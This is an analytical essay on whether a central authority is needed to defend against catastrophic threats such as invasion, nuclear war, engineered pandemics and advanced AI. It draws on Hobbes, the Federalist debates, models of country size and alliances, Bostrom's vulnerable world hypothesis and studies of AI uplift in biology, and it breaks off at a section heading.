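# Central Authority and Defence against Catastrophic Threats: Is It Necessary, and What Does It Leave to Smaller Communities?

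## What the question asks

Political thinkers have disagreed for centuries about whether a society needs a strong central authority to protect it from destruction. In the seventeenth century they worried about invasion and civil war. The dangers now also include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the misuse or escape of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One tradition holds that only a centre that can bind everyone and decide quickly can defend against threats of this size. Another holds that such a centre is one of the worst dangers a population can face, and that power should lie with smaller communities. Both sides can point to real disasters, but they often argue about different claims because "centre" and "necessary" can each mean several things.

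### The terms

A central authority is a body that can make and enforce decisions on a given matter that bind all the communities under it. It can be central for one matter and have no say in any other. It can also be central at one level but not at the next. The United States government is a central authority over fifty states, but one government among many in the world. The extreme case is world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as all humankind united under one political authority. Smaller communities are towns, regions, member states, small countries or voluntary groups that govern themselves in some matters.

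A catastrophic threat is a danger that could kill a large share of a population or permanently destroy its ability to govern itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines devastation for the whole world as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which today would be more than a billion people, or a fall of over half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade. A small country can perish without coming near that threshold. This report's definition also covers a conquest that kills few people but permanently ends self-government, and a home-grown tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

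Concentrated power is power held by a few people whom nobody else can effectively check or remove. A central authority may or may not have it. Suppose a country gives one national weather service the sole right to issue storm warnings, and every port must close when the service orders it. The service is a central authority on that matter, but its power isn't concentrated, because the legislature sets its budget, courts hear complaints against it, and a minister can dismiss its director. A dictator who commands the army, picks the judges and cancels elections is also a central authority, but his power is concentrated because nobody can dismiss him. A landowner who rules a remote valley with hired gunmen has concentrated power even if there is no central authority.

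The writer Alex Chalmers makes a similar distinction in an essay on AI that Belshaw excerpts in *The concentration of power in AI labs*. He argues that freedom has never required power to be small, only that it answer to more than one authority at a time. So an argument for central authority is not by itself an argument for concentrated power. Much of the dispute is about whether central authority tends to become concentrated power, which is a question of fact.

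### Three meanings of "necessary"

In the strict sense, central authority is necessary if no defence is possible without it. One well-documented success without it refutes the claim of necessity for that kind of threat. No number of failures can prove the claim, because an untried arrangement might have worked. Proving it takes an argument that every arrangement without central authority must fail.

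In the weaker, comparative sense, central authority is necessary if communities can defend themselves without it but do so less well. Testing this means comparing similar communities, with and without a central authority, that face the same danger, and counting deaths, delay and cost, including any harm the authority itself does. Fair comparisons are hard because communities often centralise in response to worse threats, so a central authority can look harmful when the threat caused the damage.

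The last sense is inevitability, meaning that a centre arises whether or not anyone wants it. Alexander Hamilton made an early version of this claim when he argued for a union of the American states. In *The Federalist 8* (1787), he predicted that if the states separated, they would come to fear one another. The weaker ones would raise standing armies and strengthen their executives, their neighbours would have to copy them, and peoples who loved liberty would become "willing to run the risk of being less free". The political scientist Alexander Wendt makes a claim about the whole world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he argues that the rising cost of war and the struggle of states for recognition make a world state inevitable. Such claims can be tested against the historical record of how often threatened communities merged or were conquered, and how often they stayed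 separate for long periods. A forecast also needs a rough date, because without one no evidence could ever count against it.

Each sense leaves people with a different choice. If a centre is strictly necessary, the alternative is destruction, and almost any sacrifice seems worth making. If it is only better, people have to weigh the extra safety against what they give up for it. If it is inevitable, the remaining choice is what kind of centre they get and who controls it. Even if a centre is inevitable, it does not follow that it will be any good at defence or that people should welcome it.

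### Five tasks of defence

Defence consists of at least five tasks: setting rules, paying, detecting the danger, deciding what to do, and acting. A central authority can take over any of these without taking over the rest.

Half a dozen towns and a city lie along a river. To protect them from floods, somebody must set rules, such as how high the dikes must be and where nobody may build, and somebody must pay for the dikes. Somebody must detect a coming flood by reading the gauges upstream and forecasting the crest. Somebody must also decide when to evacuate, and whether to open a floodgate that will flood one valley's farms to spare the city below. Finally, people have to fill sandbags, move patients out of hospitals and run the boats.

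The towns could hand the gauges and the floodgate to a common river board, pay for their own dikes, and rely on local volunteers for the boats. Sandbagging works well under local control because the people doing it know the streets. The floodgate is much harder to leave to the valley, because its farmers would bear the whole loss while the city took the benefit. An effect like this, of one community's choices on people outside it, is called a spillover. A general claim that flood defence "needs a centre" doesn't distinguish between these tasks.

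### Hobbes and the case for a sovereign

The argument for a central authority took its classic form in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a product of the English civil wars. Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody is safe through strength alone. People who want the same thing become enemies. Even someone content with what he has must fear attack, and his most reasonable protection is to strike first. The result is a state of war, which for Hobbes includes a standing readiness to fight as well as actual battles. Promises do not end it, because nobody can rely on the other side to keep them without a power to enforce them.

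Hobbes then considers some less demanding remedies. A small band is not enough, because a slight increase in its enemies' strength decides the fight and so invites attack. He adds that the number needed depends on the enemy feared. A large multitude without common direction also fails, because its members disagree about how to use their strength and get in each other's way. An alliance for a single war falls apart after the victory, when its members no longer share an enemy. He concludes that the only remedy left is for everyone to authorise one man or one assembly to act for all of them, so his argument is for necessity in the strict sense.

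Hobbes concludes that a people needs a common power to decide for it, and that this power must have no limits. The second claim is much more doubtful. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan* he admits that people may imagine many evils from unlimited power, but he thinks the war that follows without it is much worse. He adds that whoever wants to limit a sovereign must submit to a greater power able to do so, which only raises the same problem again. John Locke rejected the comparison in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that a ruler with no judge above him is still in the state of nature with his subjects, who are worse off than before because they have given up the liberty to defend themselves while he has gained an army. The main question is whether anything besides a greater power can restrain a ruler. Hobbes assumes a single chain of command, so his reasoning does not rule out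 several bodies that each hold part of the power and check one another.

Hobbes also did not call for a world sovereign. He wrote that kings face each other in the "posture of gladiators", but their subjects can work and trade behind their forts, so the lack of a common ruler does not bring states the misery it brings individuals. This argument depends on states being able to protect the people inside them.

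### The American quarrel of 1787–88

In the 1780s thirteen American states were joined in a loose confederation. Its Congress could decide on war, direct the army and demand men and money, but it relied on the states to supply them. In the terms of the flood example, the centre decided and the members paid. Hamilton, in *The Federalist 23* (1787), called the hope that the states would deliver "ill founded and illusory". He was a leading Federalist, as supporters of the proposed Constitution called themselves, and he argued that the tasks of defence belong together. Because nobody can foresee every danger to a nation or the means needed to meet it, he argued, the powers of defence "ought to exist without limitation", and whoever is responsible for defence must also hold the means. He added a condition that his opponents could have used. If a government's structure makes it unfit to hold such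 powers, people should reject the whole plan rather than try to make it safe by withholding them.

The opponents, or Anti-Federalists, did not deny that the confederation was weak. A New York writer who signed himself Brutus conceded its "feebleness" in *Brutus I* (1787). But he worried that the remedy would be irreversible, since a people that parts with power can "seldom or never resume it again but by force". He called taxation the great means of protection under a good government and the great engine of tyranny under a bad one. He also doubted that voters could control rulers across so large a country, because people in Georgia and New Hampshire would not know each other's views well enough to act together to replace them. *The Federalist 10*, as the University of Louisville's *On Union, Disunion and the Extended Republic* summarises it, answered the point about size by arguing that a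 large republic would be friendlier to liberty than small ones.

*Brutus, no. 7* (1788) quotes Hamilton's argument and uses its principle against him. If responsibility requires means, then the states, which protect citizens from murderers and thieves, must keep revenues of their own. This is a good reply to a central monopoly on taxes, but a much weaker one to the point about unforeseeable dangers. On that point, Brutus wrote that he believed well-governed peoples had rarely fallen to invaders, but he named no cases.

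Another Anti-Federalist proposed dividing control of the militia between the states and the union. In *Federal Farmer XVIII*, the states would appoint the militia's officers and manage it day to day under a uniform federal plan, and the union would take command only when it called the militia out. Hamilton would have doubted that the states would keep such a force ready, and the confederation's record gave him some reason to.

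### World government and advanced AI

Hobbes thought states, unlike individuals, could do without a common sovereign because they could protect their own subjects. Nuclear weapons undermined that reasoning, since a government with missiles aimed at its cities can no longer promise its subjects safety within its borders. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, although he prefers an order of mutual restraint, which he calls negarchy, to a world state.

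Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima, Albert Einstein called in the *Atlantic Monthly* for the United States to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government, as Time reported in *Einstein on Politics* (1945). He guessed that an atomic war might kill two thirds of humanity. He feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. He expected that if nations did not create such a government by agreement, the only power left after a great war would impose one. Bertrand Russell, in *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), hoped that a single power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to impose peace on the rest.

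Objections to world government were older than the atomic bomb. Immanuel Kant had warned in the eighteenth century that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that only authoritarian rule could unite a world with so little social cohesion. Soviet leaders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, dismissed the Western plans as a cover for American capitalism, and the movement stalled. No world government emerged, and by Bostrom's count in 2019, seventy-three years had passed without another atomic attack. That record is evidence against the view that nuclear war was only a few years away. It is weaker evidence that the world is safe without a central authority, since good luck would have produced the same record.

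Advanced AI has revived the dispute. *Oppenheimer and World Government*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, asks whether a world republic could help humanity control runaway AI, and Bostrom hypothesises that some future technology will make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. But AI concentrates power even without government help, because a handful of companies control the most capable models. Chalmers, in the essay that Belshaw excerpts, would leave most questions about the use of AI to professional bodies, universities and open-source communities. He makes exceptions for the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for thresholds on dangerous capabilities, which he thinks need coordination by or between states.

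### Two fears and three arguments

The people in this dispute fear two outcomes. One is that an invader, an epidemic or a weapon destroys communities because no central authority could make them act together. The other is that a central authority set up to protect everyone becomes a tyranny. Either outcome could be permanent, so societies cannot count on learning from their mistakes.

The case for central authority rests on three arguments. The argument from scale is that some defences cost more than any small community can afford and protect everyone, including those who don't pay, so each community is tempted to let others pay. The argument from a single fatal failure is that if one careless or hostile group can destroy everybody, good defences elsewhere do not help. The argument from speed is that some dangers move faster than many communities can agree, which is one reason Hamilton wanted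 an executive that could act quickly.

The three arguments mainly support centralising different tasks. Scale favours centralising payment, and speed favours centralising decisions. The danger of a single failure favours common rules and common detection of those who break them. Not all three arguments apply to every threat. An invading army calls for pooled money and quick orders, but the rest of the country can survive the loss of one frontier town. It might not survive the release of a contagious engineered virus from one laboratory.

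## The argument from scale: why defence is pooled

A line of early-warning radars costs about the same whether one million people live behind it or ten million, so ten million people can have it for a tenth of the price each. The argument from scale builds on this fact:

1. Defence is a public good. Once it exists, it protects everyone in the area, including those who didn't pay.
2. A small community therefore either cannot afford enough defence or leaves its neighbours to pay for it.
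3. So a larger unit has to provide defence.

Communities can pool their strength in an alliance and stay independent. The argument from scale therefore doesn't show that the larger unit must be a single authority with command over its members, though many people who accept the argument draw that conclusion.

### Defence as a public good

Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1950s, economists have defined a public good as one that each person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from those who don't pay. National defence became the standard example, and nuclear deterrence fits it well. If the threat of retaliation keeps an enemy from attacking, it protects a newborn child at no extra cost, and the government cannot withdraw that protection from people who evade taxes. Other kinds of defence fit less well. A family can buy its own shelter. A brigade on the northern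 border cannot guard the southern one at the same time, and an anti-missile battery can cover the capital and leave the provinces exposed, so regions that pool their money for defence can still quarrel over which of them it protects.

There is good evidence that public services generally cost less per person when more people share them. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, explains that many costs of government are fixed, so the average cost falls as the number of taxpayers grows. Populous countries spend a smaller share of their national income on government than small ones do. He also cites Hayashi, Nishikawa and Weese, who found large savings from scale in the local services of Japanese municipalities. The pattern for defence spending is harder to interpret because some small states rely on a large ally. Spolaore adds that a single world government would be most efficient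 if savings from scale were all that mattered.

### The best size for a country

Size also has a disadvantage. Everyone in a country shares its laws, official language and foreign policy, and a larger country usually contains more people who dislike them. Alesina and Spolaore weighed this disadvantage against the savings from scale in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997).

In the simplest version of their model, people live at even intervals along a line, and those who live far apart also want different things from government. A country is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle. The government costs a fixed sum k, which the citizens split equally, so in a country of size s each of them pays k/s. Each citizen also bears a cost of a for every unit of distance from the government. That distance runs from zero at the centre to s/2 at the border. It averages s/4, so the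 average cost of distance is a·s/4, and the two costs together are

cost per person = k/s + a·s/4

Enlarging the country slightly lowers the tax at the rate k/s² and raises the cost of distance at the rate a/4. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, k/s² = a/4, which gives the best size:

s = 2√(k/a)

Suppose government and defence cost a fixed 9 billion dollars a year, and every million people between a citizen and the government cost that citizen the equivalent of 1,000 dollars in unwelcome policies. The best size for a country is then 6 million people. Each pays 1,500 dollars in tax and on average loses the equivalent of another 1,500 to unwelcome policies. If an enemy builds better weapons and the fixed cost quadruples to 36 billion dollars, the best size doubles to 12 million people, because it is proportional to the square root of the fixed cost. The total cost per person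 doubles from 3,000 to 6,000 dollars. In a country that stayed at 6 million, it would rise to 7,500.

More expensive defence therefore favours larger countries, but less than proportionally. A hundredfold rise in the fixed cost would justify a country only ten times as large.

*The Number And Size Of Nations Revisited* (Radax, 2009) explains that, in the original model, citizens who vote on their borders end up with more countries than would be best. They choose a size of √(2k/a), which is about 30 per cent below the best size. With the first set of numbers above, that means countries of 4.2 million people instead of 6 million, and a cost per person about 6 per cent higher. This happens because people near a border pay the same tax as people at the centre for policies that suit them less, and when they leave they ignore the extra cost to those who remain.

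The centre could pay them to stay, but Spolaore points out that they would have to trust a promise that the centre can break once they have agreed. An outside guarantee can help. In 1971 Italy signed a treaty with Austria that promised more autonomy to the German-speaking province of Bolzano and referred disputes to the International Court of Justice.

Radax replaced the evenly spaced population with other patterns and found that the original result was the exception. It therefore doesn't show that small communities left to themselves would generally tend to be too small for cheap defence. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, let the size of the public budget vary too. He found that stable countries can be larger than the best size when private spending is a poor substitute for the public good, and defence is his example of such a good.

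### Less danger, more countries

Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, added war to the model. People meet in random pairs and divide a sum, which comes to e each if they split it equally. If they belong to different countries, the meeting turns into a conflict with probability p. Each person's share then depends on how much their country spends on defence compared with the other's. This gives citizens two reasons to prefer a large country: they meet fewer foreigners, and defence costs less per head. In a world of total size 1, the number of countries that voters settle on is

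N = √((a − p·e)/2k)

When the danger p falls, N rises, and the break-up of countries cancels some of the benefit of peace. With a = 1, e = 1 and k = 0.01, the model gives these results:

| Chance that a meeting between foreigners turns into conflict | Number of countries | Share of all meetings that end in conflict | Defence spending per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 2 | 46% | 0.23 |
| 82% | 3 | 55% | 0.27 |
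| 50% | 5 | 40% | 0.20 |

As the chance of conflict falls from 92 to 82 per cent, both conflict and defence spending rise, because there are now three countries instead of two. At 50 per cent both are lower than at the start, but with five countries, spending has fallen only from 0.23 to 0.20 per head. If the two original countries had stayed whole, it would have fallen to about 0.13.

The 1990s looked much like this. More than twenty new states appeared after the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and other countries broke up, local wars continued, and military budgets fell less than people had hoped. But Alesina and Spolaore built their model with these events in view. Their earlier paper had also predicted that democracy and economic integration, both of which were spreading at the time, would increase the number of countries. The longer record is no easier to interpret, because the end of the colonial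 empires accounts for much of the rise from 76 independent countries in 1946 to 193 in 2002, as counted in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004). The conflict model also leaves out alliances, in which small allies are tempted to let a large one pay. Alesina and Spolaore list this omission first among the model's shortcomings.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

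These models treat defence as a sum of money to which every contribution adds equally. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that separate efforts can combine in other ways. Suppose three towns make efforts of 2, 5 and 8.

If the towns' efforts are added together, they have 15 units of protection. Soldiers and guns combine roughly this way against an invading army. A unit from one town is as useful as a unit from another, so each town has a reason to hold back and rely on the others. A common tax solves that problem, and the body that collects it doesn't have to do the fighting.

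If the weakest effort determines everyone's protection, the towns have only 2 units. The usual example is a low island ringed by dikes, where the sea comes in at the lowest point. The extra height elsewhere, 9 of the 15 units, is wasted. If the towns spread the same 15 units evenly, they would have protection of 5. Quarantine works in a similar way, because an infection that enters through one port with lax controls can spread to all the others. A centre can help by setting a minimum standard, sending inspectors and giving money to the poorest town.

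Hirshleifer argued that the shortfall in voluntary effort is smaller when protection depends on the weakest stretch of dike than when everyone's efforts add up, because a town that neglects the weakest stretch immediately lowers its own protection. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. His reasoning works best when everyone has about the same to lose. A farmer on high ground has little reason to maintain his stretch, and a town that can afford only a low dike will build only a low one. Its richer neighbours can pay for a higher one without governing the town, as long as it lets them. If it refuses, they need some way to compel it, which requires more authority than collecting money does.

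If protection depends on the best single effort, the towns have 8 units of protection. Developing a vaccine and deflecting an asteroid both work this way, because one success protects everyone and lesser attempts add nothing. In Hirshleifer's analysis, voluntary effort falls furthest short in such cases, since everyone can wait for somebody else to succeed. Putting all 15 units into one project would nearly double the protection, provided the towns know which team to back. If they don't, several rival attempts may be safer.

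This kind of defence does not require anyone to rule anyone else. One rich country can provide it alone, or small countries can share the cost by contract, as the blog post *What is the optimal size of a country?* suggests after using an asteroid-warning system to illustrate the advantages of size. An epidemic can involve all three patterns at once: each hospital bed adds to the total capacity, how soon the infection arrives depends on the laxest port, and the best laboratory finds the vaccine.

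### Hamilton and Brutus on an unknown bill

The fixed cost k is hard to know in advance, which is why Hamilton refused in *The Federalist 23* to limit the powers of defence. In the model, a constitution that caps the union's revenue assumes that k has a maximum, but an enemy can always push k above it.

The formula also gives some support to Brutus's demand that the states keep revenues of their own for fighting crime. A night watch has a much smaller fixed cost than a navy. If it costs a hundredth as much, the best unit to run it is a tenth of the size of the best unit for a navy, which favours leaving the watch to smaller units with their own taxes. The economist Wallace Oates later developed this kind of reasoning into a general theorem about decentralisation.

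A fixed division of revenue could still leave the union short of money in the kind of emergency that Hamilton feared. The Constitution instead lets Congress vote any sum it likes for the army, but for no more than two years at a time, so a newly elected Congress can cut off the money.

### Whether threats create federations

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that federations begin as military bargains. Some politicians want to expand their territory or hold off an enemy but are unable or unwilling to conquer their neighbours. Others give up part of their independence because they fear an outside power or hope to share in the gains. In *National Borders, Conflict and Peace*, Spolaore (2009) cites Riker on how military threats and opportunities helped form unions such as the United States, Switzerland and Germany, and quotes Machiavelli's remark that "the cause of union is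 fear and war".

Riker studied federations that had formed, but a fair test also has to count threatened neighbours that stayed apart, as many in Europe did. *Unified China and Divided Europe*, an article in the *International Economic Review*, argues that a severe threat of invasion from one side encouraged China to centralise, while Europe faced a wider variety of smaller threats and remained divided. The article supports the claim that scale saves money, since centralisation gave China lower taxes than Europe. Centralisation also brought China faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more vulnerable to occasional sharp losses of population.

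Some federations have formed without a military threat. Belgium became one in 1993 to settle disputes between its Dutch and French speakers. Military danger often helps a federation to form, but it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Riker's thesis also concerns politicians' motives for uniting, and does not address whether their union defends people better than an alliance would have.

### Why small allies underpay

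In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why small members of an alliance tend to pay less than their share. In a simple example with two allies, a unit of defence costs 1 and protects both. If the alliance already has n units, one more is worth 9/n to the large country and 1/n to the small one. The large country buys until there are 9 units. Another unit is then worth only a ninth of its price to the small country, so the small country buys nothing.

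The best total, counting the benefit to both members, would be 10 units. This alliance is only slightly under-defended, although one member pays the whole bill. Two equal allies, each with a V of 5, can split the bill fairly and still end up much worse defended, because neither will pay for more once the total reaches 5, half the best amount. Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO's figures for 1964 that members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

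An alliance with one dominant member can thus protect its small members almost as well as a union would. However, Alesina and colleagues note that the large ally may extract direct or indirect compensation for the defence it provides.

Spolaore compares alliances and unions in a model with three equal populations and valuable land between each pair. Each pair divides its land in proportion to the two sides' weapons, without fighting. A population cannot consume what it spends on weapons. If all three disarmed, each would consume 1 unit. The table shows what happens when two of them cooperate to different degrees and the third stays alone.

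| Arrangement between the two | Weapons bought by each | Share of the land contested with the third | Consumption of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Non-aggression pact | 2/9 | 1/3 | 11/18 |
| Alliance | 1/9 | 1/3 | 13/18 |
| Political union | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Full union raises consumption by a quarter of a unit compared with no cooperation. The alliance achieves eight ninths of that gain while the two populations keep their own governments. They do better united than alone if sharing a government costs each of them less than 1/4, but a union beats an alliance only if that cost is below 1/36. If the two also spend resources fighting over the union's policies, the cost of their differences rises by half, so the original cost must be below 1/54.

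This is a serious objection to the step from pooling to a single authority, but the model favours alliances by assuming that allies always keep their promises and that defeat only means losing some land. The two allies together buy 2/9 of a unit of weapons, less than half of what the union buys and half of what their opponent has. If the opponent could conquer them permanently, they might lose everything because of that weakness. For threats of that kind, people could reasonably give up much more than 1/36 to form a union.

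### Leagues that held and leagues that failed

Some leagues have survived very dangerous enemies. Seven Dutch provinces formed a union in 1579 in which each kept its own government, and their delegates had to consult their provinces before major decisions. Spain recognised their independence in 1648, and their republic lasted until 1795. The province of Holland paid more than half of the common budget, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected. The Swiss cantons defended themselves for about five centuries with hardly any central government, helped by their mountains, until a French army overthrew the old confederation in 1798. The American states won their independence from Britain under the weak Congress that Hamilton complained about, though they needed French money, troops and ships. These cases refute the claim that defence against invasion strictly requires a single authority,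 but they do not show whether a single authority would have done better.

One way a league can fail is for a single member to come to dominate the rest. In the Delian League, which Greek cities formed against Persia in 478 BC, many members chose to send money instead of ships. Athens used the money to build up its own fleet, while the members who paid did not keep the means to resist it. When Naxos and then Thasos tried to leave, Athens subdued them by force, and the league gradually became an Athenian empire.

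Czechoslovakia had the opposite problem in 1938, when its ally did too little. France had promised to defend the country against Germany, but joined Britain in pressing it to surrender its border regions. German troops entered Prague the following March. A central government can also abandon a province, but it then loses taxpayers and soldiers of its own.

In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, an article for E-International Relations, Alesina and Spolaore credit NATO with making national defence cheaper in Europe and list this among the reasons small states have become more viable. They also warn that the alliance is not guaranteed to remain as effective. Even a reliable alliance mainly deals with enemies outside it. It can ask a member for troops, but it has no right to inspect that member's laboratories without the member's consent.

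## The argument that one failure is enough

If a virus from one laboratory could kill people everywhere, every country's safety would depend on the worst-run laboratory in the world. The argument from a single fatal failure concludes from this that a central authority must be able to find and stop dangerous people wherever they are. Bostrom's 2019 paper sets out the most careful version, although he does not endorse the conclusion outright.

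### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

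Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, any inventive science student could eventually have worked out how to make a bomb, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed even if governments had resorted to constant police raids and summary executions.

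The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means finding and stopping people before they carry out an attack. They cannot make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
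- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom set a high threshold for devastation: 15 per cent of humanity dead, or world output more than halved for over a decade. The two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed less than half that share, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how much harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

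### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type 1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. The more damage an attack can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to fall within a few years.

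Type 2a concerns powerful actors, usually states, that have a reason to use a destructive capability. During the Cold War both superpowers hid nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to disarm the other by striking first. If the submarines had been easy to find, fear of a first strike could have pushed either side into war.

In Type 2b, many people each do a little harm, and together they cause devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that the world would warm by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. No single driver or farmer would make a noticeable difference.

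Type 0 is an accident that nobody has a motive to cause. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but experts sometimes miscalculate. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

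### Policing inside countries and governance between them

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. He thinks ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research. Changing motives would not help much if a single remaining attacker could destroy everything. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

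That leaves policing and governance. A state polices the people inside its borders, while governance between countries restrains the states themselves.

| Type | Policing inside countries | Governance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1: mass destruction becomes easy | Essential, because attackers must be stopped before they act | Needed if some states cannot or will not police |
| 2a: states have a reason to attack | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential, to disarm states and inspect them |
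| 2b: many small harms add up | Ordinary enforcement after the fact is usually enough | Essential, so that no state leaves the cost to others |
| 0: hidden danger | Little help | Could enforce a delay, if somebody suspects the danger |

A state that watched its citizens perfectly could still start a nuclear war. Bostrom adds that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A treaty that abolished every nuclear arsenal would also leave a gap, because it would not stop a lone biologist from making a biological weapon.

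To show what intensive policing might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his view, the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, and the more probable the hypothesis, the stronger the reason, but other considerations may outweigh it. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and make everyone else timid. If a harmful ideology captured a world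 government, people might never get the chance to show that something else works better. He does assert, however, that a general ability to cope with Type 1 inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

### Five premises

The argument for a central authority against Type 1 threats has five premises:

1. Somebody will eventually discover a technology that can cause devastation.
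2. The technology will be cheap and easy enough for many people to use.
3. At least one of them will use it.
4. Defence after the attack has begun will fail.
5. Only a central authority can prevent the attack.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent. A one-in-three chance of devastation would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it, but people would still have to ask whether they could tolerate a central authority with a monopoly on force.

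### Whether a black ball exists

Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He describes an alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which catastrophic technologies are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it, because experts have been wrong about nature before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would "never go off". Nielsen adds that the danger also depends on circumstances. For example, whether a new pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

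The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg estimates that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and notes that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

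These observations count against people who say that the world is already growing steadily more vulnerable. They count for less against Bostrom, who makes no such claim and worries about a sudden jump. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of the power of explosives up to 1940. But if past trends cannot refute the hypothesis, they cannot support it either, so the first premise rests mostly on a judgement about how many such discoveries remain to be made.

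Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor because it treats discovery as random. He compares technology to a car, where a good mechanic does not know every part but has a mental map of what the parts do and which are likely to fail. Researchers could make a similar map of possible technologies, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's remedies. The map would allow much narrower controls, but somebody would have to decide which research counts as dangerous and keep everyone else away from it. Somebody would also have to guard the map, because it could help an attacker.

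### How cheap an attack would be

Nuclear weapons are a mildly reassuring case because the main barrier to getting them is fissile material, which is hard to make and which governments control. Energy is not what keeps them out of most people's hands. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars if bought as electricity, and that one large American bomb cost about 8,000 dollars per kilotonne.

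Biology may have no such barrier, and AI could supply some of the missing expertise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps, however. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

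Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

The two studies are compatible, since knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Practical laboratory skill was therefore still a barrier in mid-2025. AI has become much more capable since, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do now. It also doesn't show what a trained team could do, and Bostrom's disease scenario involves five people working for a year.

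### A million capable people

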